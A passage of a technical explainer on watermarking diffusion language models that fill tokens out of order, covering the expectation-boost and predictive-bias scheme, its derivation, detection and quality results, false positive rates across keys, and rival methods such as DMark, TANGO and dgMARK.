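# Watermarking diffusion language models that generate tokens out of order

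## Why out-of-order generation breaks the usual text watermark

A text watermark is a statistical signal that a language model's operator hides in its output. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the right key can detect it with a short program and so trace the text to its source. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the red-green watermark, now the most widely used kind. They wanted a defence against fake news and cheating on coursework, and a way to help researchers keep machine-written text out of training data. They built it for autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from left to right.

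Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions, or blanks, and fill them in over many steps, in any order. The red-green watermark chooses which words to favour at each position based on the words just before it, which a diffusion model may not have generated yet. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025), published at ICLR 2026, proposes a way around this.

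The problem already applies to commercial products. Inception released its diffusion language model Mercury 3 in October 2026, and its *Diffusion at Scale* lists voice and chat support, tutoring, real-time search and web navigation among the model's early uses.

### The red-green watermark

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit to get the token's weight, then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. Adding a constant δ to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2.

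Kirchenbauer and colleagues insert the watermark between the logits and the softmax. For each new token, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take the context, meaning the last k tokens. In the simplest version k is 1, so the context is the previous token alone.
2. Put the context and a secret key through a hash, a fixed rule that turns them into a number.
3. Use that number to seed a random number generator, which marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and leaves the rest red.
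4. Add δ to the logit of every green token, apply the softmax, and draw the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The same key and context always give the same green list, so anyone with the key can recompute the list at every position of a finished text without access to the model.

The boost has more effect when there are more plausible tokens to choose from. Suppose many tokens are about equally likely and the green ones, with γ = 0.25, hold a quarter of the probability. A boost of δ = 2 raises their share to 71%. After "Barack", however, nearly all the probability is on "Obama", so boosting other tokens by 2 changes almost nothing. The watermark is therefore weak in predictable passages and strong in open-ended prose.

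The context length trades secrecy against robustness to editing. With a one-token context, an attacker could feasibly work out many of the green lists by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which. A longer context creates too many lists for this to be practical, but each edited token then causes the detector to use the wrong lists for several tokens after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a context of two or three tokens for the basic scheme.

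The detector counts green tokens. A writer without the key picks them at rate γ by chance. With γ = 0.25, the value that Gloaguen and colleagues use, an unwatermarked text of 300 tokens contains 75 green tokens on average. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 7.5, so most unwatermarked texts of this length contain between 60 and 90.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues converted the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its expected value, and used the normal curve to estimate the probability. A test meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts then has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations, or 92.4 tokens, so it flags any text with 93 or more green tokens. But the normal curve only approximates the exact binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Under the binomial distribution, an unwatermarked text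 has 93 or more green tokens about 1.1% of the time and 94 or more about 0.8% of the time. Flagging no more than 1% of unwatermarked texts therefore requires a minimum of 94 green tokens, just over 31% of the text.

The discrepancy is trivial here but large further into the tail. In the opening example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of the 36 tokens in a watermarked passage are green, where chance would give 9. They put the probability of this at 6 in 100 trillion, but the exact binomial figure is about 5 in 100 billion. Either probability is low enough to identify the text as watermarked, but the approximation overstates the evidence, which is the wrong way to err for a tool that may be used to accuse people.

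Gloaguen and colleagues run an exact binomial test. To make it valid, they colour each token green independently with probability γ, whereas the original scheme fixes the size of the green list. They also count each pair of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had advised, because a human author who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to contain many green tokens would otherwise inflate the green count. The test still assumes that the keyed hash behaves like true randomness, which *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) states explicitly for the same kind of test.

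### How a diffusion language model fills in a text

Most of the watermarking experiments use two models, LLaDA and Dream, both built to generate tokens in arbitrary order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its training masked a random share of the tokens in ordinary text and had the network predict them. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dream, which has 7 billion parameters.

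To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts from an answer of fixed length in which every position is masked. The network takes in the prompt and the masked answer and returns a probability distribution for every masked position at once. The sampling program picks a token for each of these positions, keeps a few, and masks the rest again. The next step repeats this with slightly more text in place. With 300 positions and 300 steps, the program keeps one token per step on average, so it discards 299 of the 300 tokens it picks in the first step. Using fewer steps means keeping more tokens at a time, which is faster but produces worse text.

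Nie and colleagues define LLaDA's sampler so that a token it keeps is never changed later. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival watermark for the same models, describes diffusion decoding more loosely, as a process that can also overwrite finished tokens. Overwriting would make watermarking harder, because a context could change after the watermark had used it.

The operator chooses which guesses to keep. In theory the selection should be random, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep the most probable guesses and mask the rest again, a rule they call low-confidence remasking. They also divide the answer into blocks and complete them from left to right, filling the positions within each block in any order. *dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) lists further rules, such as starting with the positions whose distributions are least spread out.

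Hong and No point out that generation order changes the range of texts real models produce, though it would not for a perfect model. Order also has a considerable effect on quality. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched LLaDA from random order to one based on the spread of the distributions, without a watermark, the logarithm of its perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model) fell by 0.5. Operators therefore have good reasons to choose an order that does not suit the watermark.

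### The missing context

Suppose the sampler fixes "tea" at position 12 while position 11 is still blank. The green list for position 12 is computed by hashing the token at position 11, so the sampler has no list to favour yet. When it later places "hot" at position 11, the green list for position 12 is determined, but "tea" is on it only by chance, one time in four. The detector still counts "tea" when it scores the text.

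The obvious fix is to watermark a token when its context has already been generated and otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use this naive adaptation as the baseline for their own designs. How well it can work depends first on how often the context is ready.

If tokens are generated in a uniformly random order, a token's k context positions are all filled before it 1/(k + 1) of the time. The watermark applies only when the token is the last of these k + 1 positions to be filled, and each position is equally likely to be last. Except at the edges of the text, this holds whether the context lies to the left, to the right or on both sides.

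The table applies this to a 300-token text with γ = 0.25. For illustration, the last column uses assumed green-token rates of 50% where the watermark applies and 25% elsewhere.

| Context length k | Share of positions with context ready | Positions watermarked | Expected green tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, filled left to right | all | 300 | 150 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 150 | 112.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 100 | 100 |
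| 3 | 1/4 | 75 | 93.75 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 60 | 90 |

With a four-token context, the average watermarked text would fall below the strict threshold of 94, although the boost is as strong as before wherever it applies. The detector cannot compensate by skipping the positions that the watermark missed, because the finished text does not show the order in which its tokens were generated. More text helps only slowly, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length while the random variation grows with its square root. Halving the share of positions where the watermark applies therefore quadruples the length needed for the same confidence.

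The half of the tokens that the naive adaptation can watermark is probably also the less useful half. In random order, a token filled in after its left neighbour arrives on average two-thirds of the way through generation, while one filled in before its left neighbour arrives on average a third of the way through. Later tokens have more finished text around them, which usually narrows the choice, and adding δ has the least effect when the choice is narrow.

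Real samplers depart from these fractions. Wu and colleagues counted available contexts while LLaDA answered questions from ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, and found the preceding token in place for 67% of tokens. Their experiments used blocks of 32 tokens and kept the most confident guesses first. Blocks alone would raise the figure from one half to only 52%, because the first position in a block always has its left neighbour and, in random order, the other 31 have it half the time. The remaining 15 points must come mostly from the confidence rule, probably because a model's confidence tends to be highest at blanks next to finished text, and at the start of each block all the finished text lies to the left. If the sampler goes strictly from left to right, every context is ready and the naive adaptation is identical to the original watermark, but the model can then no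 longer generate tokens out of order.

Faster sampling makes context available less often, because two neighbours that the sampler fixes in the same step cannot serve as context for each other. This problem does not arise at one token per step, but if an operator filled 256 positions in random order over 8 steps, a one-token context would be ready only 44% of the time.

Given these numbers, Gloaguen and colleagues' statement that "barely any tokens" have a full context looks too strong, at least for short contexts. Their main LLaDA experiments filled blocks of 25 tokens in random order, so by the same arithmetic 52% of tokens would have a full one-token context and 37% a full two-token context. The phrase would fit contexts of about ten tokens. Their practical conclusion does not depend on it, because the naive adaptation with a one-token context still missed more than a third of watermarked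 LLaDA texts at a 1% false positive rate.

A simple way to avoid this problem is to ignore context. Unigram, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, draws a single green list from the key and uses it at every position of every text. Its context length k is 0, so the fraction 1/(k + 1) is 1 and the watermark reaches every token, whatever order the model fills them in. But with one fixed list, the false positive rate varies widely from key to key, and an attacker has only one list to reconstruct.

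## How the scheme watermarks a token whose context is not yet known

Unigram needs no context, but it is limited to one fixed green list. Gloaguen and colleagues keep the context and use information that an autoregressive model lacks. At every step, a diffusion model returns a probability distribution for every blank, including those whose tokens will later serve as context. While position 11 is empty, the green list for position 12 is not yet determined, but the sampler can use the distribution at position 11 to compute how likely each list is. It can then favour tokens that are green on the likely lists.

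### The optimisation problem

Call the model's own distribution at position t p_t. Gloaguen and colleagues look for a replacement q_t at every position that makes the expected green share as large as possible while staying close to p_t. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q, p) = Σ_u q(u) log(q(u)/p(u))

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q moves probability onto tokens that are unlikely under p. If p splits evenly between two tokens, the divergence is about 0.1 when q splits 72:28 and 0.69 when q puts everything on one token. The scheme limits the divergence at each position to a number ε, as a proxy for preserving text quality.

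Writing down the expected green share takes two more objects. The green matrix G has a row for every hash value and a column for every token, with a 1 where the token is green under that hash and a 0 where it is red. The hash distribution h_t(q) lists the probability of each hash value at position t when the neighbouring tokens come from q. The probability that position t ends up green is then h_t(q)ᵀ G q_t, which runs through all combinations of hash value and token and adds up the probabilities of the green ones. Summing over positions gives the objective:

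J(q) = Σ_t h_t(q)ᵀ G q_t

This is the expected number of green tokens, and dividing it by the length of the text gives the expected green share. The formula treats a token and its context as independent. They are independent in the network's output, which has a separate distribution for each position, but not in language, where "New" makes "York" much more likely.

Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the best q has the form

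q_t ∝ p_t exp(δ_t α_t)

where α_t is the gradient of J with respect to q_t. In plainer terms, α_t(u) measures how many more green tokens to expect for each unit of probability moved onto token u at position t. In the logits, the solution adds δ_t α_t(u) to the score of token u, so it looks much like the ordinary red-green boost with a graded value in place of the 1 or 0.

The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into a price. Let λ_t be the price of KL divergence at position t, and μ_t the price of the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. At the best q, a small change in the probability of any token u gains nothing once these prices are paid, so

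α_t(u) − λ_t(1 + log(q_t(u)/p_t(u))) − μ_t = 0

Rearranging shows that log(q_t(u)/p_t(u)) equals α_t(u)/λ_t plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula, with δ_t = 1/λ_t. A tight limit means a large λ_t and a small δ_t. The divergence increases with δ_t, so only one value of δ_t meets the limit exactly.

A follow-up paper, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026), gives a shorter proof for a single position whose neighbours stay fixed. Each token has a score s, and the aim is to choose the distribution q that maximises the expected score minus KL(q, p)/β. If q* is the distribution proportional to p exp(βs), this objective equals a constant minus KL(q, q*)/β. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at q = q*.

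The theorem has three limitations. The solution is implicit, since α_t depends on the neighbours' new distributions, which in turn depend on q_t. The equation is only a necessary condition. J multiplies neighbouring distributions together and can have several peaks, so a q that satisfies the equation does not always maximise J. The problem also assumes that the sampler draws the whole text from q at once, whereas a real sampler keeps one or a few tokens and then runs the network again. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the tilt as optimal for the estimated gain from one choice, not for the detector's final score.

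### Expectation boost and predictive bias

With a one-token context, the hash is simply the previous token, and the objective becomes the sum of q_{t−1}ᵀ G q_t over all positions. Each q_t appears in it twice, once as the token whose colour is at stake and once as the context for position t + 1. The gradient therefore has two parts. Evaluated at the model's own distributions, with one constant δ, the solution is

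q_t ∝ p_t · exp(δ Gᵀp_{t−1}) · exp(δ G p_{t+1})

Gloaguen and colleagues call the first factor the expectation boost. It raises each token's logit by δ times the probability that the token will be green, averaged over the possible previous tokens. If the previous token is already in place, that probability is 1 or 0 and the boost is the ordinary one. The second factor, the predictive bias, raises each token's logit by δ times the probability that the next token will be green if this token is its context. With longer contexts, several positions depend on each token, and the bias has a term for each position.

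The predictive bias also works when the sampler fixes a token before the one to its left, which is where the naive adaptation fails. Suppose again that the sampler has fixed "tea" at position 12 and then fills position 11. The distribution at position 12 now has all its weight on "tea", so the bias adds the full δ to every word after which "tea" is green. If "iced" is such a word and "hot" is not, "iced" becomes more likely relative to "hot", and choosing it makes "tea" green. In any neighbouring pair, the sampler applies the full bias towards a green pair to whichever token it fills later. The naive adaptation does this only when the left token is filled first. The exception is a pair that the sampler fixes in the same step, for which the bias on both tokens relies on predictions.

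When generation runs left to right and the model does not predict later tokens, the scheme reduces to the ordinary watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The context is complete, so a single row of G applies. The objective for the next token is the total probability of the green tokens in that row. Its gradient is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, so the formula adds δ to the green logits. A diffusion model generating from left to right still predicts later positions, so the predictive bias remains.

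### A worked example

Suppose δ = 4 and the model assigns equal probability to tokens *x* and *y* at a blank position. The previous position is also blank. It will hold token *a* with probability 0.7, which makes *x* green and *y* red, or token *b* with probability 0.3, which makes *x* red and *y* green. The next position will hold token *u* with probability 0.8 or token *v* with probability 0.2. Token *u* is green only after *x*, and *v* is green only after *y*.

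The expectation boost adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to the logit of x and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to that of y. The gap of 1.6 multiplies the odds of x by e^1.6, or about 5, and raises its probability to 0.83. The predictive bias adds another 3.2 to x and 0.8 to y. The total gap of 4 multiplies the original odds by about 55 and raises the probability of x to 0.98.

| Terms in use | Probability of x | Chance this position is green | Chance the next is green | Expected green tokens | KL cost |
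|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Expectation boost | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| Predictive bias | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

Here both terms favour x, so using both raises its probability further but also distorts the model's distribution more. Including both terms matters more when they favour different tokens. If the roles of u and v are swapped, so that the likely next token is green only after y, the expectation boost alone still raises the probability of x to 0.83. But the expected number of green tokens falls from 1.00 to 0.93, because the gain at this position is smaller than the loss at the next. With both terms, the probability of x drops to 0.31 and the expected number of green tokens rises to 1.04.

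The table uses the neighbours' original probabilities, but the sampler also tilts those probabilities when it reaches each neighbour. In the original example, if x has been chosen and the model's predictions stay the same, the probability of a would rise from 0.70 to 0.99 and that of u from 0.80 to slightly over 0.99. With these later tilts, even choosing between x and y by a fair coin toss would give 1.94 expected green tokens, compared with 1.99 when both terms guide the first choice. The example exaggerates this effect because it has only two candidates per position, but later tilts can clearly often make up for a poor early choice.

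Wu and colleagues describe a simpler way to handle a missing context, called predictive watermarking. It takes the most likely token for the blank on the left and applies the full boost as if that token were already there, even when the guess is uncertain. If a had probability 0.51 and b 0.49, this rule would still raise the probability of x to 0.98, but the chance of a green token would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51. The expectation boost would raise the probability of x to only 0.52, so it distorts the choice very little when there is little to gain.

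### The algorithm

The watermark sits between the network and the sampler. At each diffusion step, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network to get p_t for every position.
2. Compute the hash distribution h_t at every position from these probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient α_t, using only the 50 most likely hash values and the 50 most likely tokens at each position.
4. Multiply p_t by exp(δα_t) and rescale the result so that it sums to 1.
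5. Pass the result to the sampler, which works as it would without a watermark.

Done by brute force, the second step would take a lot of computation for longer contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a two-token context has 10 billion possible values, and the program would have to repeat the count at every position. Gloaguen and colleagues choose hashes whose structure makes this unnecessary.

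SumHash adds the ID numbers of the context tokens. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, the same operation that gives the odds for the total of two dice. The fast Fourier transform computes this convolution in time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the vocabulary.

MinHash shuffles the vocabulary into a random order and uses the lowest rank among the context tokens as the hash. The hash is at least s only if every context token has rank s or higher, so the probability of this, A(s), is the product of the probabilities that each context token has rank s or higher. The probability that the hash is exactly s is A(s) − A(s + 1), though the paper prints this difference with the sign reversed. If two context tokens have rank s or higher with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and rank s + 1 or higher with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4,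 the hash equals s with probability (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10.

The formula in step 4 evaluates α_t at the model's p, although the theorem requires it at the solution q. To get closer to the solution, the program can repeat steps 2 to 4 on the tilted distributions. Gloaguen and colleagues have no proof that this converges, and by default they stop after one pass.

Gloaguen and colleagues divide the reported δ by the number of context tokens to make contexts of different sizes comparable, so δ = 5 with a two-token context means 2.5 in the formula. Kim and colleagues note that the official code halves δ and applies the tilt before the temperature, a setting that divides all logits before the softmax. At the temperature of 0.5 used in the main experiments, this division doubles the tilt, which cancels the halving. At a temperature of 1, the same reported δ would have half the effect.

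The detector is the same as for the ordinary watermark and counts each pair of context and token only once. J, however, counts every green token, repeated or not, so the sampler goes on favouring a green pair that is already in the text and can no longer add evidence. Kim and colleagues tested a correction in their own version of the scheme, using LLaDA's low-confidence order. At δ = 3 and δ = 4, 21% of responses fell into repetition loops without the correction and 14% with it. Loops were rare under any method when tokens were generated in random order, as in Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiments.

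### Which parts of the scheme matter

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the scheme's components on LLaDA with 600 prompts. They plotted detection rate against log perplexity to compare variants at equal text quality. Using the expectation boost and the predictive bias together worked better than using either alone.

Kim and colleagues found that looking ahead improved detection. Their version uses a two-token context, green lists partly learned from data, and half weight on the look-ahead term. Adding that term raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 39% to 64% at δ = 2, from 71% to 89% at δ = 3, and from 90% to 96% at δ = 4, with little change in perplexity. The extra term also strengthens the overall push toward green tokens, so a comparison at equal KL divergence is fairer. In that comparison, looking ahead still added 0.80 to an average z-score of about 3 at δ = 3.

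The predictive bias achieves this large gain even though it relies on poor predictions. When the next position is blank, the bias uses the same forecast for it whichever candidate the sampler is considering, although the candidate may change that forecast. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the text reads "have received investment from", followed by blanks. Before the first blank is filled, the model's top predictions for the second are "wide" and "with". If the first blank is filled with "individuals", they become "and" and "with", and if it is filled with "a", the top prediction is "diverse". In a sample of uncertain choices, placing a candidate changed the most likely token at a blank neighbour 74% of the time. Scores based on the old forecasts had a correlation of only 0.39 with scores from rerunning the network for each candidate.

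Rerunning the network for every candidate improved the forecasts but raised the average z-score at δ = 3 only from 4.25 to 4.66. Kim and colleagues attribute the modest gain partly to the later tilts, which give the sampler another chance to make the neighbours green. Forecasts are also unnecessary when the neighbour is already in place, as "tea" was, because the sampler can then compute exactly which candidates make it green.

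The computational choices had little effect on detection. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant difference between SumHash and MinHash. Keeping only the top 10 hash values and tokens worked almost as well as keeping 100, so the default of 50 loses almost nothing. Further passes through the tilt brought very small gains, while the computation required rose in proportion to their number. The gains are probably small because a second pass adjusts for how the neighbours are expected to change after the first, and the sampler makes those adjustments anyway at later steps, using the token it actually placed.

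The choice between fixing ε and fixing δ mattered much more. The theorem fixes ε and lets δ_t vary, so the program must search at each position for the δ_t that uses all of ε. Gloaguen and colleagues implemented this search and were surprised to find that detection was much worse than with a constant δ at equal perplexity.

The paper explains the result with two tokens that are equally likely and equally good, one green and one red. The ideal watermark would always choose the green token, since this wouldn't make the text any worse. But always choosing it would push the KL divergence above the cap. With ε = 0.1, the green token's probability can rise only from 0.50 to 0.72, whereas a constant δ of 4 raises it to 0.98.

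A fixed ε also makes the bias too strong where the text is predictable, which is where changing a token does the most harm. Suppose the only sensible token is red and a green alternative has a probability of 1 in 10,000. To use up the same allowance of 0.1, the search has to raise δ_t to about 5.4, and the unsuitable token then appears 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% under a constant δ of 4. When red and green are equally likely, the same allowance permits a δ_t of only 0.94.

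A constant δ is still consistent with the theory if the limit applies to the total KL divergence over the text instead of to each position. The proof then has a single multiplier λ, and hence a single δ, and the sampler uses most of the allowed divergence where it gains the most green tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend a constant δ unless the operator needs a guaranteed limit on KL divergence.

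## How reliably it is detected, and what it costs

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their main test with a constant δ on 600 prompts from WaterBench, a benchmark for text watermarks. A third of the prompts ask for long explanations, a third are questions about finance, and the rest are general instructions. Both models generated in random order at a temperature of 0.5, averaging one token per step, and LLaDA worked in blocks of 25. The researchers kept answers of 150 to 300 tokens and discarded extremely repetitive ones.

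With a one-token context and δ = 4, the detector flagged 99% of LLaDA's watermarked texts and 99% of Dream's at a 1% false positive rate. Under the naive adaptation, which skips tokens whose context is missing, it flagged 63% and 49%, respectively. With two-token contexts and δ = 5, the detector again flagged 99%, compared with 69% to 83% under the naive adaptation.

At δ = 4, the scheme also needed only about 50 tokens to reach the detection rate that the naive adaptation reached with about 350. The evidence grows with the square root of length, so this sevenfold difference implies that the surplus of green tokens per position is about √7, or 2.6, times as large. The naive adaptation reaches about 52% of positions in this setting, which alone would explain a factor of 1.9. The rest probably arises because the positions it misses include those filled early, where a boost has the most effect.

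### What the watermark does to the text

To measure quality, Gloaguen and colleagues computed perplexity with a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 10 for style, consistency, accuracy and ethics. They also ran six benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table gives the results for a one-token context and δ = 4.

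| Model and watermark | Detected | Log perplexity | Judge's score | Mean accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | – | 1.56 | 8.95 | 59.4 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| LLaDA, naive | 63% | 1.93 | 8.48 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| LLaDA, full scheme | 99% | 1.90 | 8.43 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 73.0 |
| Dream, none | – | 1.94 | 8.45 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 38.1 |
| Dream, naive | 49% | 2.27 | 7.95 | 35.8 | 54.7 | 13.5 |
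| Dream, full scheme | 99% | 2.32 | 7.76 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 36.8 |

The loss of quality in these settings is larger than the minimal impact the paper's abstract describes. Perplexity rises from 4.8 to 6.7 on LLaDA, or about 40%, and by about 46% on Dream. The judge's score falls by half a point on LLaDA and by 0.7 on Dream. The naive adaptation harms the prose about as much, but its watermark is detected far less reliably.

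MMLU accounts for nearly half of LLaDA's accuracy loss. The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so if the right letter is red and a wrong one is green, the watermark can change the answer. Hong and No found almost the same drop, from 64.8% to 55.8%, when they applied the ordinary red-green watermark to LLaDA from left to right, so the problem is not unique to this scheme. An operator could avoid the problem by turning off the watermark for very short answers, which contain too little evidence for detection anyway.

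With a one-token context, the watermark barely changes Dream's mean accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because Gloaguen and colleagues ran the benchmarks at a temperature of 0.1, where one token usually has nearly all the probability, so the watermark may have changed very few tokens. Yet the naive adaptation, which biases fewer positions, cut Dream's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K by almost two-thirds. The two programs may therefore have applied biases of different strengths. With two-token contexts, the full scheme also lowered Dream's GSM8K score, to about 24.

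In October 2026, Kim and colleagues reran the official code on the same 600 prompts. They used LLaDA's default order, which first fills the positions where the model is most confident. They also used a different scoring model and judge, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

| δ | Detected at 1% false positives | Log perplexity | Judge's score | Answers with repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
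| No watermark | – | 1.30 | 9.12 | 19% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.32 | 9.13 | 19% |
| 3 | 86% | 1.39 | 8.97 | 23% |
| 4 | 96% | 1.51 | 8.62 | 26% |
| 5 | 98% | 1.60 | 8.15 | 31% |

At δ = 3, perplexity rises by only 9%, but the detector misses one text in seven. Raising detection above 95% lowers the judge's score by at least half a point. Kim and colleagues trace most of that drop to repetition loops, which the scheme encourages. Gloaguen and colleagues had found no increase in repetition, but they generated tokens in random order and filtered out the worst cases.

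### Temperature, filling order and number of steps

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which leaves less room for the watermark to influence which token is chosen. Gloaguen and colleagues tested LLaDA at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and found that the same detection rate required more distortion at lower temperatures. The scheme clearly outperformed the naive adaptation at all three.

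Filling the least uncertain positions first has a similar effect, because the sampler tends to choose each token when few alternatives are left. With this order, the scheme still detected nearly all 300-token LLaDA answers at δ = 3, though MMLU accuracy again fell by about 9 points. When LLaDA generated strictly from left to right, both methods improved and the gap between them almost closed. The scheme kept a slight lead, which Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to the predictive bias.

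Using fewer steps raised the detection rate at a given δ. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that their theory assumes the sampler draws the whole text at once, and sampling in fewer steps is closer to that. Another likely reason is that with fewer steps, the sampler fixes more tokens while their distributions are still wide. However, using fewer steps also makes the text worse.

The scheme also works when a model fills a gap in an existing text. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with DreamOn, a version of Dream that can lengthen or shorten the gap as it writes. They gave it news articles with 200 tokens missing between a 100-token opening and a 100-token ending. The scheme reached 99% detection with almost no increase in perplexity. They ran this test at a temperature of 0.8, which makes watermarking easier than the 0.5 used in the main experiment.

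### False positives

A detector set to a 1% false positive rate may exceed that rate with some keys. An operator may use one key for a long time, and an unlucky key would produce more false accusations than expected throughout. Gloaguen and colleagues ran detectors with 100 different keys on 10,000 unwatermarked news texts of 200 tokens each.

| Watermark | Highest false positive rate for any key | Standard deviation between keys |
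|---|---|---|
| Unigram (no context) | 17.0% | 1.2 points |
| This scheme, one-token context | 1.7% | 0.3 points |
| This scheme, two-token context | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

Unigram does badly because most English texts share the same common words. If a key happens to put many of them on the green list, it raises the score of nearly every text. When the green list depends on the previous token, this effect averages out over many more token combinations. With a two-token context, the remaining variation is about what random sampling of 10,000 texts would produce alone.

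Adjusting Unigram's threshold for each key would not fully solve the problem, because the right threshold would also depend on the kind of text. Gloaguen and colleagues found that Unigram was also harder to detect than their scheme at equal perplexity, especially when the watermark was weak.

### Rival designs

Wu and colleagues' DMark extends their predictive watermarking, which guesses a token's left neighbour if it has not been generated yet. DMark also favours tokens that would make the right neighbour green, and guesses that neighbour too if it is missing. This amounts to Gloaguen and colleagues' formula with each neighbour's distribution replaced by its single most likely token.

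Wu and colleagues tested the parts of their design separately on 200-token texts, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. When LLaDA continued web texts, the naive adaptation detected 49.6% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Guessing the left neighbour alone raised this to 54.2%, using both sides without guessing raised it to 74.2%, and combining the two raised it to 92.0%. Across all their models and datasets, the full design detected between 92.0% and 99.5%.

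*LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) uses only the neighbours already present, so it doesn't have to guess missing ones. The sampler hashes the left neighbour with one key and the right neighbour with another, and each hash marks half the vocabulary green. It adds δ to a token's score for each green list that contains the token, and ignores any neighbour that is still blank. The detector checks every token against both lists.

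This takes little compute, but it dilutes the evidence. The detector makes two checks on each adjacent pair of tokens, and the sampler can influence only the one that belongs to the token it fills later. The other comes out green only by chance. With the same surplus of green results on the influenced checks, the extra noise would double the length of text needed for detection. In Raban and colleagues' own tests, however, LR-DWM matched DMark's balance of detection and perplexity.

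*TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wasted check. Its key sorts the vocabulary into numbered colour classes, and the colours of any two tokens two places apart must satisfy a fixed arithmetic rule. With four colours numbered 0 to 3, for example, the rule might require the two numbers to add up to 1 or 5. The sampler can fill either token first and then work out which colour the other needs. Arabi and colleagues report detecting nearly all unedited watermarked texts on two models.

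Hong and No's dgMARK changes the order in which blanks are filled, without altering the model's probabilities. A keyed hash assigns each token a 0 or a 1, and a token matches if that value agrees with whether its position is even or odd. At each step the model proposes a token for every blank, and the sampler fills in the matching proposal with the highest confidence. A stronger version tries the three best candidates and keeps the one that leaves the most matching proposals for the next step. The basic version takes 1.16 times as long as unwatermarked generation, and the stronger version takes 2.7 times as long.

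Hong and No concede that a perfectly trained model would defeat their method, because the order in which it generates tokens would no longer affect its text. That seems too pessimistic when the model samples its proposals at random, since the sampler discards a non-matching proposal and draws another later. Suppose a perfectly trained model has two independent blanks to fill, each with an even chance of a match. The chance that at least one proposal matches is three in four, and the remaining blank gets a fresh draw, so the expected number of matches is 1.25 instead of 1.

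Comparisons between dgMARK and Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme conflict. Hong and No used LLaDA 1.5 and a strict threshold that would wrongly flag about one unwatermarked text in 30,000. Basic dgMARK with random sampling detected 92.9% of watermarked texts at a perplexity of 5.27, while Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme at δ = 2 detected 91.7% at 6.04. dgMARK also scored higher on GSM8K (76% against 64%). In Kim and colleagues' tests at a 1% false positive rate, Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme at δ = 4 had a higher detection rate than dgMARK (96.0% against 92.7%) and lower log perplexity (1.51 against 1.55). But the judge in those tests preferred dgMARK's text (9.07 against 8.62), which also had fewer repetition loops.

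*Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues, 2025) seeds the random numbers with the token's position, which the sampler always knows, instead of its context. Every token in the vocabulary gets a random number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over the random numbers, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high ones.

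On 1,000 WaterBench prompts, this method detected 96.0% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unwatermarked ones. The judge's average score fell from 8.33 to 7.60, a surprisingly large drop for a method that is unbiased at each step. One possible cause is that the seeds repeat at regular intervals along the text, so the same tokens repeatedly get high numbers. Bagchi and colleagues introduced this repetition so that the detector still works when a text's opening is missing, and they acknowledge that it changes the distribution.

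Two papers at ACL 2026 embed a message of several bits, which could identify a user or a model version. In *From TDMA to CDMA*, Huang and Wan (2026) spread the whole message across all the tokens, whereas earlier methods assigned different parts to different tokens. In *You Can Have a Second Chance*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) aim to embed the message while preserving the model's output distribution. They watermark a token only when its context is stable, and mask some unwatermarked tokens again so that the model can regenerate them. They report that this adds no diffusion steps.

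### Speed, perplexity and temperature 0
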